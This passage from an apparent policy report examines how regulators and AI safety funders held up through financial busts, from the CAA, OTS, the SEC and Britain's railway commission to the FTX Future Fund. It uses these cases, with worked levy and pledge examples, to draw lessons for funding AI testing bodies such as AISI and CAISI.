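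Airlines were losing huge sums, so the CAA postponed a planned increase in its charges for two years rather than charge more for each flight to recover the money. It also froze recruitment, paused big projects and cut the pay of board members and senior staff by 5–15% for five months. These cuts saved £8.2 million, less than a quarter of the lost income, because most of the CAA's costs were fixed, at least in the short run.

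The government covered most of the rest. The Department for Transport gave the CAA £10 million in spring 2020 and in July offered up to £41 million more. It based the offer on the CAA's cash forecasts and said it intended to provide more if the CAA needed it to carry out its legal duties. The CAA drew only £37 million of the £51 million because it received more of its usual income than it had expected. Its average headcount fell by only 11. According to the CAA's *Annual Report & Accounts 2021/22*, government support continued the following year.

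This helped because the CAA's work had not fallen by nearly as much as 44%. Cargo planes were still flying. Pilots who couldn't take their usual tests or medical exams needed extensions, and the CAA had to check that airlines could safely restart after months on the ground. At the end of 2020, it also took over work from the European Union's aviation safety agency because of Brexit. The CAA reported that its inspectors completed the necessary site visits, though this is its own account. If it had cut staff in line with its fees, it would have had about half the people to do all this.

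The Alberta Energy Regulator oversees oil and gas in Canada's main oil-producing province. A levy on companies had always paid for its entire operating budget, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Government of Alberta announces six month funding of industry levy* (2020). When oil prices collapsed in March 2020, Alberta's premier announced that the province would pay the levy for six months. The Alberta Energy Regulator's *Bulletin 2020-18* (2020) puts the total levy for the year at C$226.5 million, with taxpayers paying C$113 million and companies the rest. The regulator also cut its base fees for wells that produced very little.

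The regulator's approved levy stayed the same, so the province was really helping the companies, and it called the payment "industry relief". The Narwhal reported that Alberta had also delayed C$65 million in industry payments towards cleaning up orphan wells, whose owners have gone bankrupt or disappeared. The Pembina Institute, an environmental research group, objected that an indefinite delay with no repayment plan undermined the principle that polluters should pay. A slump can leave more wells without owners when the surviving companies are least willing to pay for them. An AI levy could have the same problem if bankrupt developers left behind models that someone had to monitor.

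Governments might not rescue an AI testing body as quickly. Airlines hadn't caused the pandemic, and governments were already spending heavily to keep businesses from failing. Ministers might be less generous after a crash that many voters blamed on AI companies. The CAA also had legal duties that somebody had to carry out before normal flying could resume. In Britain and the United States, AI companies can sell their models without any test by AISI or CAISI, so closing either body wouldn't stop any product from going on sale. A law requiring testing would give the testers a much stronger claim to emergency money.

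### The regulator that relied on Washington Mutual

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised American thrifts, which take savings deposits and make mostly mortgage loans. Congress created it in 1989 to be funded by fees that thrifts paid twice a year. Unlike the NRC, it could keep the fees it didn't spend.

OTS first ran into financial trouble before the housing boom, losing more than $23 million between 1998 and 2000. American Banker's *OTS Likes One-Exam Model, Cuts Examiners* reported that in 2002 the agency was reducing its staff of 1,165 by a fifth and expected to lose at least 60 of its 685 examiners. It also replaced separate examinations on consumer-protection law with a single combined examination, before which thrifts would evaluate themselves. Community groups said the new system would turn one of the strictest regulators into the softest.

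Thrifts could also leave OTS by converting into ordinary banks, which took their fees to another regulator. American Banker's *Split Decision on an Activist OTS Director* reported that thrifts were doing this while OTS was in deficit, and that some people wanted to merge OTS with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. An agency in that position has a reason to keep lenders happy.

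The cuts went ahead, and American Banker later reported that a fifth of the staff eventually left. Meanwhile, the mortgage business was booming. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) *Annual Report* (2007) put the growth in the industry's assets at more than 55% in five years. OTS started hiring again and recruited 165 examiners from 2006, but they needed several years of training, and only nine examiners completed it in 2008. The cuts from one slump had probably left OTS short of experienced staff during the next boom, when lenders were taking the biggest risks.

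Washington Mutual mattered more to OTS than any other lender. It had about $300 billion in assets, and its fees paid for 12–15% of the OTS budget, according to a 2010 statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. It failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. Senator Carl Levin's investigators concluded that OTS had treated Washington Mutual as a "constituent" and repeatedly ignored its own examiners' findings about the lender's risky strategy. American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs* adds that OTS had fought off a push for a tougher approach from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures savers' deposits.

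Routine performance figures gave little warning. The Office of Thrift Supervision started 94% of its safety examinations on schedule in 2008, and 93% of thrifts had one of the agency's top two ratings. An AI testing body could also complete every planned evaluation and still fail to act on what its staff found.

Losing Washington Mutual hurt the finances of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) less than the agency expected. The assets of the thrifts it supervised fell from $1.57 trillion in September 2007 to $1.18 trillion a year later, apparently mostly because of that failure. OTS forecast that its revenue would drop by 27% in 2010, to $181 million, and that it would need 23% fewer staff. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of Thrift Supervision's Fiscal Years 2010 and 2009* (2010) puts actual revenue at $229.8 million. That was 14% less than in 2008. Spending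 held steady at about $232 million, and savings easily covered the $2.2 million loss.

Although savings had protected OTS's work from the slump, Congress had lost confidence in the agency and abolished it in the financial reform law of 2010. The OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve took over its duties in July 2011. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of Thrift Supervision's Financial Statements* (2011) shows that OTS still had $285.4 million in cash the day before the handover. Nearly everything it owned went to the OCC, so the money continued to pay for supervision.

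The evidence is mixed on whether fee funding caused OTS's failure to control Washington Mutual. Lenders that OTS had supervised began to report more bad loans after new regulators took over, which suggests that OTS had been lenient. But the OCC is also funded by fees from the banks it supervises, and it was stricter with the same lenders, so fee funding alone can't explain the leniency. Relying on one big payer, competing with other regulators for business and having leaders who favoured light regulation could each have contributed.

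*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) provides some evidence that it matters who supervises a bank. Federal and state officials take turns examining many American banks, which allows a comparison of the same bank under both. Banks reported more bad loans under federal officials, and bank failures were more common in states whose officials were more lenient. Differences in staff and the influence of local industry each explained part of the gap. The paper examines leniency in general and does not isolate the effect of fees.

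### An AI levy with three or four payers

In 2008 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised 818 thrifts, and the largest, Washington Mutual, still paid up to 15% of the agency's budget. A levy on the leading AI developers might have only three or four payers. Even if they paid equally, each would provide 25–33% of the money, about twice Washington Mutual's share.

The effect of losing one depends on how the levy works. If each developer pays a fixed percentage of its revenue, the testing body loses that developer's whole contribution. If the law fixes the total, as New York's does, the others have to make up the difference. When a developer that paid a share *s* of the total drops out, the others' bills rise by

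*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

assuming that they divide the extra cost in proportion to what they already pay.

| Share paid by the developer that drops out | Income lost if the rate is fixed | Rise in the others' bills if the total is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (Washington Mutual, low estimate) | 12% | 14% |
| 15% (Washington Mutual, high estimate) | 15% | 18% |
| 25% (one of four equal payers) | 25% | 33% |
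| 33% (one of three equal payers) | 33% | 50% |
| 50% (one dominant developer) | 50% | 100% |

Suppose four developers pay equal fees to fund a testing budget of $100 million, about what AISI and CAISSI spend together. If the fee rate were fixed, the failure of one developer would leave a gap of $25 million. In 2020, the CAA's emergency measures saved about 6% of what it would otherwise have spent. If the AI testers saved the same share, they would save $6 million and still have to find $19 million or lay people off.

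If the total fee were fixed, the three remaining developers would each pay about $33 million instead of $25 million. That is less than 0.3% of what Anthropic spent last year, so a large developer could easily afford it. If two of the four failed, the survivors would pay $50 million each, still a small expense for a company like Google. Fixing the total therefore solves most of the financial problem at this scale.

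A fixed total also makes it easier for the testers to be tough. If they find a serious flaw in a new model from a developer that is nearly out of money, delaying the release could put the company out of business. Under a fixed rate, that would put a quarter of the testers' budget at risk. Under a fixed total, the other developers would cover the loss, as long as they could pay. But those developers would have a reason to lobby for a smaller total, as reactor owners do when other reactors close. Three or four companies can also agree more easily than 818 can.

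A developer might also stop paying fees without going out of business. An AI company could leave a voluntary scheme, such as the one Demis Hassabis wants to start with, much as a thrift could switch regulators. Under New York's law, a developer whose revenue fell below the threshold could stop paying even if millions of people still used its models. A national levy tied to the models, and not just to the company's current sales, would be harder to escape. It would also continue if a richer company bought the developer, provided the levy covered the buyer too.

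Capping the share that any one company could pay would also reduce dependence. With a cap of 10%, four developers could provide at most 40% of the budget, and taxpayers would have to provide the rest. The levy would need at least ten companies to cover the whole budget, and it could reach that number by including chipmakers, cloud companies and data-centre owners. This wider base would protect the testers if one developer failed, but much less in a general stall, because most of those companies depend on the same AI spending.

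## What happened to tax-funded oversight and research after busts

Legislatures have a mixed record of keeping tax funding steady when an industry shrinks, although supporters of insulated budgets expect it to hold. After Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, Parliament abolished a new railway commission but kept the safety inspectors. British and American officials cut funding for AI research in the 1970s and 1980s when the results disappointed them. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, when there was no bust. Between 2001 and 2005, it more than doubled the budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

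### Britain's railway commission

In the mid-1840s British investors rushed to buy railway shares. Parliament had to approve every new line, and in 1846 alone it passed 263 acts for about 9,500 miles of railway. Companies never built about a third of these lines, and share prices kept falling until 1849.

Safety inspection began before the mania. UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1840* required companies to give the Board of Trade, the government's commerce department, a month's notice before opening a line, which gave its inspectors time to examine it. From 1842 the Board could delay the opening if an inspector thought the line unsafe.

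In August 1846, near the peak, Parliament moved this work to a separate board, the Commissioners of Railways. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, ministers meant to give the commissioners a power the Board of Trade lacked, to make companies keep to the terms of their own acts of Parliament. But the law only set up the office. The Earl of Clarendon, a minister, told the House of Lords that it was "only the framework of subsequent legislation". A bill to supply the new powers failed in 1847. The commissioners blamed a crowded parliamentary timetable, while George Bankes, an MP who wanted to close the commission, blamed opposition from landowners and railway companies.

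Bankes attacked the commission twice in the spring of 1848, when MPs were looking for savings everywhere. George Hudson, an MP who also ran several large railway companies, supported him. According to Hansard, Hudson said that supervision shouldn't cost more than £3,000 a year and that Parliament had been "in an excited state" when it created the commission. William Gladstone, a future prime minister who had once run the Board of Trade, made a better argument. He said Parliament had set up a body to control the railways before deciding what the control would be, and still hadn't decided a year and a half later.

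The table combines Bankes' figures for costs, the government's figures for mileage and the grant for 1850.

| Year | Supervising body | Cost a year | Miles of railway open | Cost per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | Board of Trade | £1,370 | 1,952 | £0.70 |
| 1845 | Board of Trade | £3,302 | 2,441 | £1.35 |
| 1848 | Commissioners | £13,522 | 3,816 | £3.54 |
| 1850 | Commissioners | £7,946 | At least 5,000 | £1.59 or less |

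Henry Labouchere, the president of the Board of Trade, replied that the figures for earlier costs were too low because other clerks at the Board had helped. He thought the true figure was about £4,000, or £1.64 a mile in 1845. If he was right, the cuts had returned spending per mile to roughly its level before the commission.

Labouchere also pointed to the growing workload in the second debate, Hansard's *The Railway Commission*. Companies had opened 196 miles of line in 1844 and 780 in 1847, and he expected about 1,200 in 1848. Parliament had approved many of these lines during the boom, but inspectors had to examine them while share prices were falling. The commissioners had also handled 126 requests from companies for more time, work that the slump probably created. This fits the argument for insulation well, because the need for inspection was still growing after investors' money had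 begun to run short.

Parliament cut the commission anyway. Its chief, Edward Strutt, had lost his seat and resigned, and Labouchere took over the job without a salary. Similarly, NIST's director was filling in for CAISI's missing director in 2026. The commission had undergone "considerable reductions" by February 1849, according to Hansard. Hansard also shows that a committee had already recommended abolishing the commission when MPs granted the £7,946 in August 1850.

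Fatal accidents did not save the railway commission. In May 1851, after two bad crashes, an MP asked whether the government would seek powers to make companies keep a safe distance between trains. Hansard records Labouchere's reply that he did not expect to, and that he doubted passengers would be safer if the government took responsibility away from railway directors. Parliament abolished the commission eleven weeks later.

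But the inspectors kept working. The UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act, 1851* returned the commissioners' powers to the Board of Trade and let it keep their staff. The National Archives' *Railway Inspectorate* lists the inspectors' reports as one series from 1840 to 1964, and *175 years making Britain’s railways safer* (2015), a history by the current regulator, ORR, traces the inspectorate back to the 1840 act. Companies still had to give notice before opening a line, so the lines still had to be inspected. Even Bankes wanted supervision to continue, with engineers instead of lawyers.

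But the inspectors' authority was limited. In 1849 one of them refused to approve a viaduct over the River Trent because he was uneasy about its new design. Leading engineers said he was wrong, critics threatened a parliamentary inquiry, and the inspectorate approved the viaduct unchanged. The engineers may have been right, but an AI tester who had doubts about an unfamiliar kind of model could come under the same pressure.

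The inspectors also couldn't order changes to a line that was already open. For years they urged companies to adopt automatic brakes, to link points with signals so that the two couldn't conflict, and to keep each train out of a section of track until the one ahead had left it. In June 1889 a crash near Armagh, in Ireland, killed 80 people on a Sunday school outing. Within two months Parliament let the Board of Trade make all three measures compulsory, at least 38 years after MPs first heard the request for a safe distance between trains.

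### Three government AI programmes

Governments have also cut AI research before. Research grants are easier to end than legally required inspections, and much AI safety work depends on grants.

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. Researchers had spent two decades predicting machines that would translate languages and solve everyday problems. In his 1973 report, Lighthill found that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised". One of his main complaints was the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers ten possible actions at each step has 100 sequences to search after two steps and 10 billion after ten, so methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones.

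The Council published replies from other scientists alongside the report. The government still ended its support for AI research at most British universities, though some work continued, notably at Edinburgh. Some researchers went abroad, including Geoffrey Hinton, who earned a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh in 1978 but struggled to find funding in Britain and moved to the United States. He later won a Nobel Prize for research on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI.

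There was hardly any AI industry in 1973, but one eminent outsider's opinion gave officials enough reason to cut research funding. Safety research could face a similar review in a slump. AISI's directors meant their November letter about its limitations as a warning, but a finance ministry looking for savings could read it as proof that the research wasn't working.

Large-scale funding returned to British AI research after about a decade because ministers were worried about competition from Japan, not because anyone had refuted Lighthill. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason by logic and do many calculations at once. Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, which put about £350 million of public and industry money into computing research, including AI, between 1984 and 1990.

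Japan spent more than ¥50 billion on the Fifth Generation computer project and kept paying for the full ten years, even though the Tokyo stock market began to collapse in 1990. The project produced working prototypes, but by then ordinary computers were so fast that few customers wanted specialized ones. Most of the researchers were on loan from electronics companies and could go back to them. The long commitment protected the research through a bust, as supporters of insulated funding would hope, but it also kept money going to a design with little market, which is the kind of waste opponents worry about.

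The United States responded to Japan with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Pentagon spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, promised a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage a battle. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office. He thought the leading AI programs of the day were just clever programming, and he cut AI funding severely.

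The initiative continued, with more of its money going to faster computers. Some AI projects survived, including Carnegie Mellon University's driverless vehicles, which laid the groundwork for later self-driving cars. But the $1 billion total doesn't show what happened to AI researchers after 1987. Similarly, a government in a slump could move "AI security" money from testing models to defending networks without cutting the total.

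### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on technical subjects, from nuclear weapons to medicine. By 1995 the office had 143 full-time staff and cost about $22 million a year, roughly twice CAISSI's regular budget.

The OTA had strong formal protections: a founding statute, a director with a six-year term, a board of six Democrats and six Republicans, and published reports. People now propose these protections, among others, for the American AI testing centre.

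Republicans won both houses of Congress in the 1994 elections and promised to cut Congress's own spending. Many of them considered the OTA wasteful, and some thought it hostile to their party. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, led a failed attempt to save it. Congress stopped funding the OTA, and it closed in September 1995. The office remained legally authorized because Congress did not repeal the 1972 law that created it.

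The economy was growing when the OTA closed. Netscape, an early web browser company, had sold shares to the public the month before, in one of the events that started the dot-com boom. Congress lost the OTA just before it had a lot of new technology to understand. Like CAISSI's losses in 2025 and 2026, the closure shows that a change in politics can do the same damage as a bust, even when there is no bust.

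A multi-year appropriation would have kept the OTA open longer, perhaps until tempers cooled. An endowment would have protected it even better. But the OTA was also easy to close because nobody outside Congress needed it. No company needed its approval, and no law required anyone to read its reports. In 2002 Congress asked GAO to try some technology assessments, and GAO set up a larger team for them in 2019, 24 years after the OTA closed.

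### The Securities and Exchange Commission after Enron

During the dot-com boom, trading grew much faster than the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and over 1,000 employees, about a third of the total, left between 1998 and 2000, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2004).

Technology shares peaked in March 2000, but the crash did little at first to increase the budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In early 2002 the White House proposed raising it by 6.6% for the following year, to about $467 million. By then the energy company Enron had collapsed after hiding its debts, and many of its employees had lost their jobs and retirement savings. WorldCom, a telecoms company with fraudulent accounts, went bankrupt in July 2002. That month the president signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on company accounts that authorised $776 million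 for the SEC, according to a timeline by the Government Accountability Office. Congress provided $716 million in February 2003.

The dollar figures in the table come from the SEC's *Budget History* (2025), and the staff numbers, which are yearly averages, come from the SEC's *Frequently Requested FOIA Document* (2009).

| Fiscal year | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $423 million | 2,936 |
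| 2002 | $514 million | 3,009 |
| 2003 | $716 million | 3,060 |
| 2004 | $812 million | 3,550 |
| 2005 | $913 million | 3,851 |
| 2006 | $888 million | 3,695 |
| 2007 | $882 million | 3,465 |
| 2008 | $906 million | 3,511 |

From 2001 to 2005 the SEC's budget rose by 116% and its staff by 31%. Much of the money went to higher pay and better computers, both of which the agency badly needed.

The SEC's staff grew slowly at first, with only 51 more people in 2003 than the year before despite a budget increase of $202 million. The agency spent the first five months of that fiscal year on stopgap funding and had trouble finding accountants. The Los Angeles Times' *Cut Proposed for SEC Budget* reported that it returned $120 million unspent, and that Congress cut about $30 million from its next request because the agency was hiring too slowly. Meanwhile, state regulators, rather than the SEC, uncovered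 a new scandal over mutual fund trading. A testing centre as small as CAISSI would find it even harder to absorb a sudden increase in funding. It would help to have job descriptions, security clearances and exemptions from hiring rules ready before the money came.

The new law also required SEC staff to review every listed company's accounts at least once every three years, up from an average of once every six in 2002, according to Hillman's (2003) testimony to Congress for GAO, *Securities and Exchange Commission*. More than 17,000 companies reported to the SEC, and it could now cite this legal duty when it asked for more reviewers.

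Attention soon faded, and between 2005 and 2007 the SEC's budget dipped by 3% and its staff fell by 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC actions fall 9% on job vacancies* reported that the agency had restricted hiring in 2006 to close a $48.7 million gap, caused partly by overspending on its new headquarters. The SEC brought 574 cases that year, down from 630. GAO later found that the number of investigative attorneys dropped by 11.5% between 2004 and 2008. The SEC therefore entered the 2008 financial crisis with fewer investigators, though its total staff was still well above the 2001 level. After the crisis, Congress raised the budget again, to $1.32 billion in 2012.

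The SEC collects fees from companies and stock exchanges, although Congress decides how much of the money it can spend. In 2007 the SEC collected $1.54 billion, far more than its $882 million budget, according to InvestmentNews' *So much for strapped*. Congress could therefore increase the agency's budget without using tax money, an advantage that an AI testing body would lack.

The scandals also involved company accounts, which the SEC was supposed to check. Enron had hidden debts in separate companies that it controlled, and some critics of the AI boom worry about its off-balance-sheet borrowing. If an AI crash exposed false accounts, lawmakers would probably fund more accountants at the SEC again, but they would have no particular reason to fund more testers at CAISI.

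### Victims, legal duties and allies

The next table compares the cases on three factors that might explain why some bodies kept their funding. The entries are judgements, and "victims" means people whose losses the public could connect with the body's actions or inaction.

| Case | Visible victims | Legal duty to inspect | Allies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway commissioners | Yes | Inherited, with no new powers | Few | Abolished in 1851 |
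| Railway inspectors | Yes | Yes, before a line opened | Even some of the commission's critics | Survived |
| British AI research | No | No | Few outside the field | Cut after 1973 |
| Fifth Generation | No | No | Trade ministry and manufacturers | Ran its full term |
| Strategic Computing | No | No | Depended on who ran one office | AI work cut from 1987 |
| OTA | No | No | Some in both parties | Closed in 1995 |
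| SEC | Yes | Yes, for every listed company | Both parties, for about three years | More than doubled, then slipped |

These few cases can't show how often tax-funded bodies survive a bust. They are well known partly because something dramatic happened in them. An inspectorate that carried on quietly through a slump would have left little record of debate, so these cases may make tax funding look less stable than it is. To estimate the survival rate, researchers would have to list all the oversight bodies in industries that had a bust and track what happened to each one.

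The cases are useful mainly for ruling out simple explanations. In 1851 Parliament abolished the railway commission within weeks of fatal crashes, so visible victims weren't enough to protect oversight. They mattered much more in 1889, when the Armagh crash killed far more people and inspectors had been asking for years for the measures Parliament then adopted. Armagh supports campaigners who want a finished AI bill ready before a crisis, although Parliament was responding to a disaster, not a fall in share prices. Financial losses alone had brought the SEC little before 2002, when fraud gave the public someone to blame.

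A legal duty to inspect is the explanation that best fits the results. Both bodies with a specific job that companies couldn't avoid survived, while most of the others lost funding or closed. But legislators may give legal duties to bodies they already value, so the duty may partly reflect support rather than cause it. The SEC's later cuts also show that a duty to inspect doesn't guarantee enough inspectors.

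The effect of having allies is harder to judge, because almost every body had some. The Fifth Generation had the strongest, since the ministry that paid for it had also designed it and the manufacturers supplied its staff. Allies like these are risky for an oversight body, because they may expect good news. Strategic Computing's AI researchers had the support of a friendly office until its head changed. The inspectors were in a better position, because even people who disliked the commission agreed that somebody should inspect a railway before passengers used it.

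AISI and CAISI are closer to the research programmes in this respect, since no company has to wait for their tests. Britain or the United States could change this by requiring developers to give notice before releasing a frontier model, much as the 1840 rule required notice before a railway opened. This would cost very little and give the testers work that still had to be done in a slump. They would also need a power to delay releases, like the Board of Trade's 1842 power to delay railway openings, or a developer could wait out the notice period.

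## What happened when donors' wealth collapsed

Independent AI safety groups have no annual appropriation, and no law obliges anyone to keep funding them. One donor's fortune collapsed in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. The bankruptcy also ended a charitable fund that had become, in less than nine months, a major source of money for AI safety.

### What the Future Fund promised and paid

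FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion, according to Fortune (2022). More than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, received budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and the fund typically approved the grants they chose within 72 hours.

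Published totals for its giving differ by more than a factor of two, mostly because they count different things.

| Total | What it seems to count |
|---|---|
| $90 million | Money the Future Fund had paid out by autumn 2022 |
| $132 million | 262 grants and investments agreed by June 2022 |
| $160 million | Awards agreed by 1 September 2022 |
| $210 million | The same $160 million, plus $50 million promised by regrantors |

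The last total comes from ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). ChainCatcher is a cryptocurrency news site, and other counts put the regrantors' share closer to $30 million. The fund had probably promised between $160 million and $210 million. If it paid only $90 million, then $70–120 million never arrived, but I wouldn't rely heavily on either end of that range.

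AI accounted for 76 of the 262 grants made by June, but only about $20 million of the money. Regrantors chose 60 of the 76, at an average of roughly $180,000 each. The recipients included students, academics and new organisations, along with many independent AI safety researchers, a grantee recalled in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*. By August the AI total had reached about $32 million. For comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $7 million on AI safety in all of 2022, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

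University researchers lost money too. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that, across all the fund's subjects, at least 20 researchers at top universities had grants of more than $100,000 each. But a university can often keep researchers on for a few months while they look for another grant, while independent researchers have no employer to do that.

The fund's team resigned as FTX failed. In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments.

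### What grantees gave back

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it, because a bankruptcy estate can sometimes claw back gifts to repay creditors. Under American law, this is easiest for payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, in this case from mid-August 2022, but the estate could also pursue older ones.

FTX's lawyers worked from a list of more than 1,200 donations, starting with the largest, and concluded that the smallest weren't worth the cost of recovering. *FTX Examiner Report*, by Molly, quotes a court examiner's findings that by 2024 the lawyers had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing anyone. That figure covers donations from the whole FTX group, so it can't be subtracted from the Future Fund's totals. Molly, who was following the case for another funder, also knew of many people with grants under $50,000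 who had received clawback letters.

The harm to each group depended on whether it had spent the money. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, had received $1.25 million. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC announced that it would set all of it aside for FTX's customers and creditors, whether or not the law required this. ARC called the decision straightforward because it hadn't spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. By 2024 it had returned the money, minus legal and administrative costs.

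Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, was in a much worse position. By its own account, it had spent almost all of its roughly $4 million when FTX collapsed. It offered the FTX estate a large part of its remaining assets, and the estate refused without a counter-offer. Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023 and stayed in the red until around the third quarter.

Larger institutions could repay FTX money in full. Stanford University told Fortune (2023) that it would return all its FTX gifts, about $5.5 million. Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities that housed several effective altruism projects, repaid $26,786,503, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. According to *EV updates*, any other donors whose money went towards the settlement had agreed to that use. Effective Ventures then decided to turn its projects into separate organisations, partly because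 the crisis had shown the drawbacks of keeping them within one legal structure.

Some groups dealt with the estate's lawyers for a long time. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that FTX was asking a court, almost a year after the bankruptcy, for information about at least $6.5 million it had transferred to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit.

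### Who filled the gap

The obvious replacement was Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. But its own capital had fallen in 2022, partly because Meta's shares had dropped. That November it paused most new commitments in AI safety, biosecurity and effective altruism, though it kept making some urgent grants.

The pause lasted less than two months. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes how Open Philanthropy chose a new standard. Staff ranked nearly all its grants in these areas from the previous 18 months, and some made by FTX's funders, by asking which of any two they would keep if they had to choose. They also estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its capital had to last 20 to 50 years. Then they set a cutoff in the ranking,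 relying heavily on intuition.

By value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's past grants met the new funding bar, and another 30% would have qualified under certain conditions. Karnofsky nevertheless expected total spending in these areas to stay flat or rise, because FTX had left so many good projects without a funder. A group could therefore lose its grant because of stronger competition, even if its donor's giving hadn't fallen. The boom had made this worse by encouraging people to leave other jobs and start safety projects.

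Tallinn's fund raised its AI safety spending to about $30 million in 2023, but that fell back to $13.2 million in 2024. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, had to appeal for help. Linch wrote in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* that the fund wanted about $2.7 million for six months and more independence from other funders. Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder in the field, agreed to match donations up to $3.5 million, and donors had used up the offer by December 2023, according to Caleb in *EA Funds organisational update*. The fund therefore relied partly on Open Philanthropy in its effort to become more independent.

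Governments and AI companies also began to pay for more safety work. The timing was lucky, because OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI, while the US National Science Foundation and several AI companies started research funds. A later version of *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimated total funding from the main grant-makers at $111.2 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy provided 57% of that, and the National Science Foundation and two company-backed funds together provided 21%.

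An AI stall would probably hurt nonprofits more than FTX's collapse did, mainly because AI companies and many of the remaining donors would become poorer at the same time. In 2022, nonprofits lost one donor just as AI began to attract far more money.

### Where the money comes from now

Open Philanthropy was already raising money from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna when it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It is still by far the largest funder of AI safety work. The table uses estimates compiled in mid-2026 by the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and many of them are best guesses.

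| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Its shareholding in OpenAI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Tallinn |
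| Five others | $46 million | $150 million | Various |

On these figures, Coefficient's share would fall from about three-quarters of the total to a little over half. The true shares are uncertain because some grants pass through two funders and appear twice. The bulletin also seems to count a wider range of work than the 2024 estimate, so the figures probably overstate how steeply giving has grown.

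A new funder may still depend on the same donors. Lightcone Commons, one of the five others, got its initial funding from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* said that Moskovitz and Tuna have given away their Anthropic stake, but that this might just pass the conflict of interest to whoever received it.

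The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $220 billion at the company's valuation in spring 2026. It plans to give away $1 billion that year across all its causes, which is less than 0.5% of the stake. If OpenAI lost nine-tenths of its value, the same grants would still be less than 5% of the remaining stake. But the foundation would have to raise the cash, and it is difficult for such a large owner to sell shares in a falling market.

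Anthropic's founders could soon outgive everyone in the table. All seven have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026. The article cited Forbes' estimate that each held about 1.8% of the company. At Anthropic's $380 billion valuation at the time, the seven pledges were worth $37.8 billion. Other employees have made pledges too.

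Anthropic went public in November 2026, so the pledged shares now have a market price that can change daily. If the founders still hold the stakes Forbes estimated, they have pledged about 10% of the company. Each $100 billion change in its value would move the value of their pledges by about $10 billion, ten times what Coefficient expects to give to AI safety in 2026.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, and it told Transformer that it also refuses money from their executives and from people it works with directly on major risk decisions. This protects it from capture by donors, but METR would also miss much of the windfall in donations if Anthropic's shares did well.

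### When the shares halve before anyone sells

How much a fall in share prices hurts a charity depends on how far the money has already travelled.

| Where the money is | Effect if the shares halve | Can the donor change their mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged, but still in the donor's own shares | Halves | Usually, because most pledges aren't legally binding |
| In a charitable fund that still holds the shares | Halves | They can't take it back, but may be able to choose another cause |
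| In a charitable fund that has sold the shares for cash | None | As above |
| Already spent by the grantee | None | No |

Suppose a donor pledges 800,000 shares when the price is $100, and an evaluator expects to receive the $80 million in ten annual payments of $8 million. The donor moves 200,000 shares into a charitable fund, which sells half of them for $10 million and keeps the rest. Then the price falls to $50.

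The fund now has its $10 million in cash and $5 million in shares. The donor's other 600,000 shares are worth $30 million. The pledge has shrunk from $80 million to $45 million, which would pay the evaluator for a little over five and a half years, ignoring investment returns. The evaluator wouldn't notice at first, because the cash covers the first 15 months. After that, somebody would have to sell shares at half their old price, and a donor who expected a recovery might prefer to wait.

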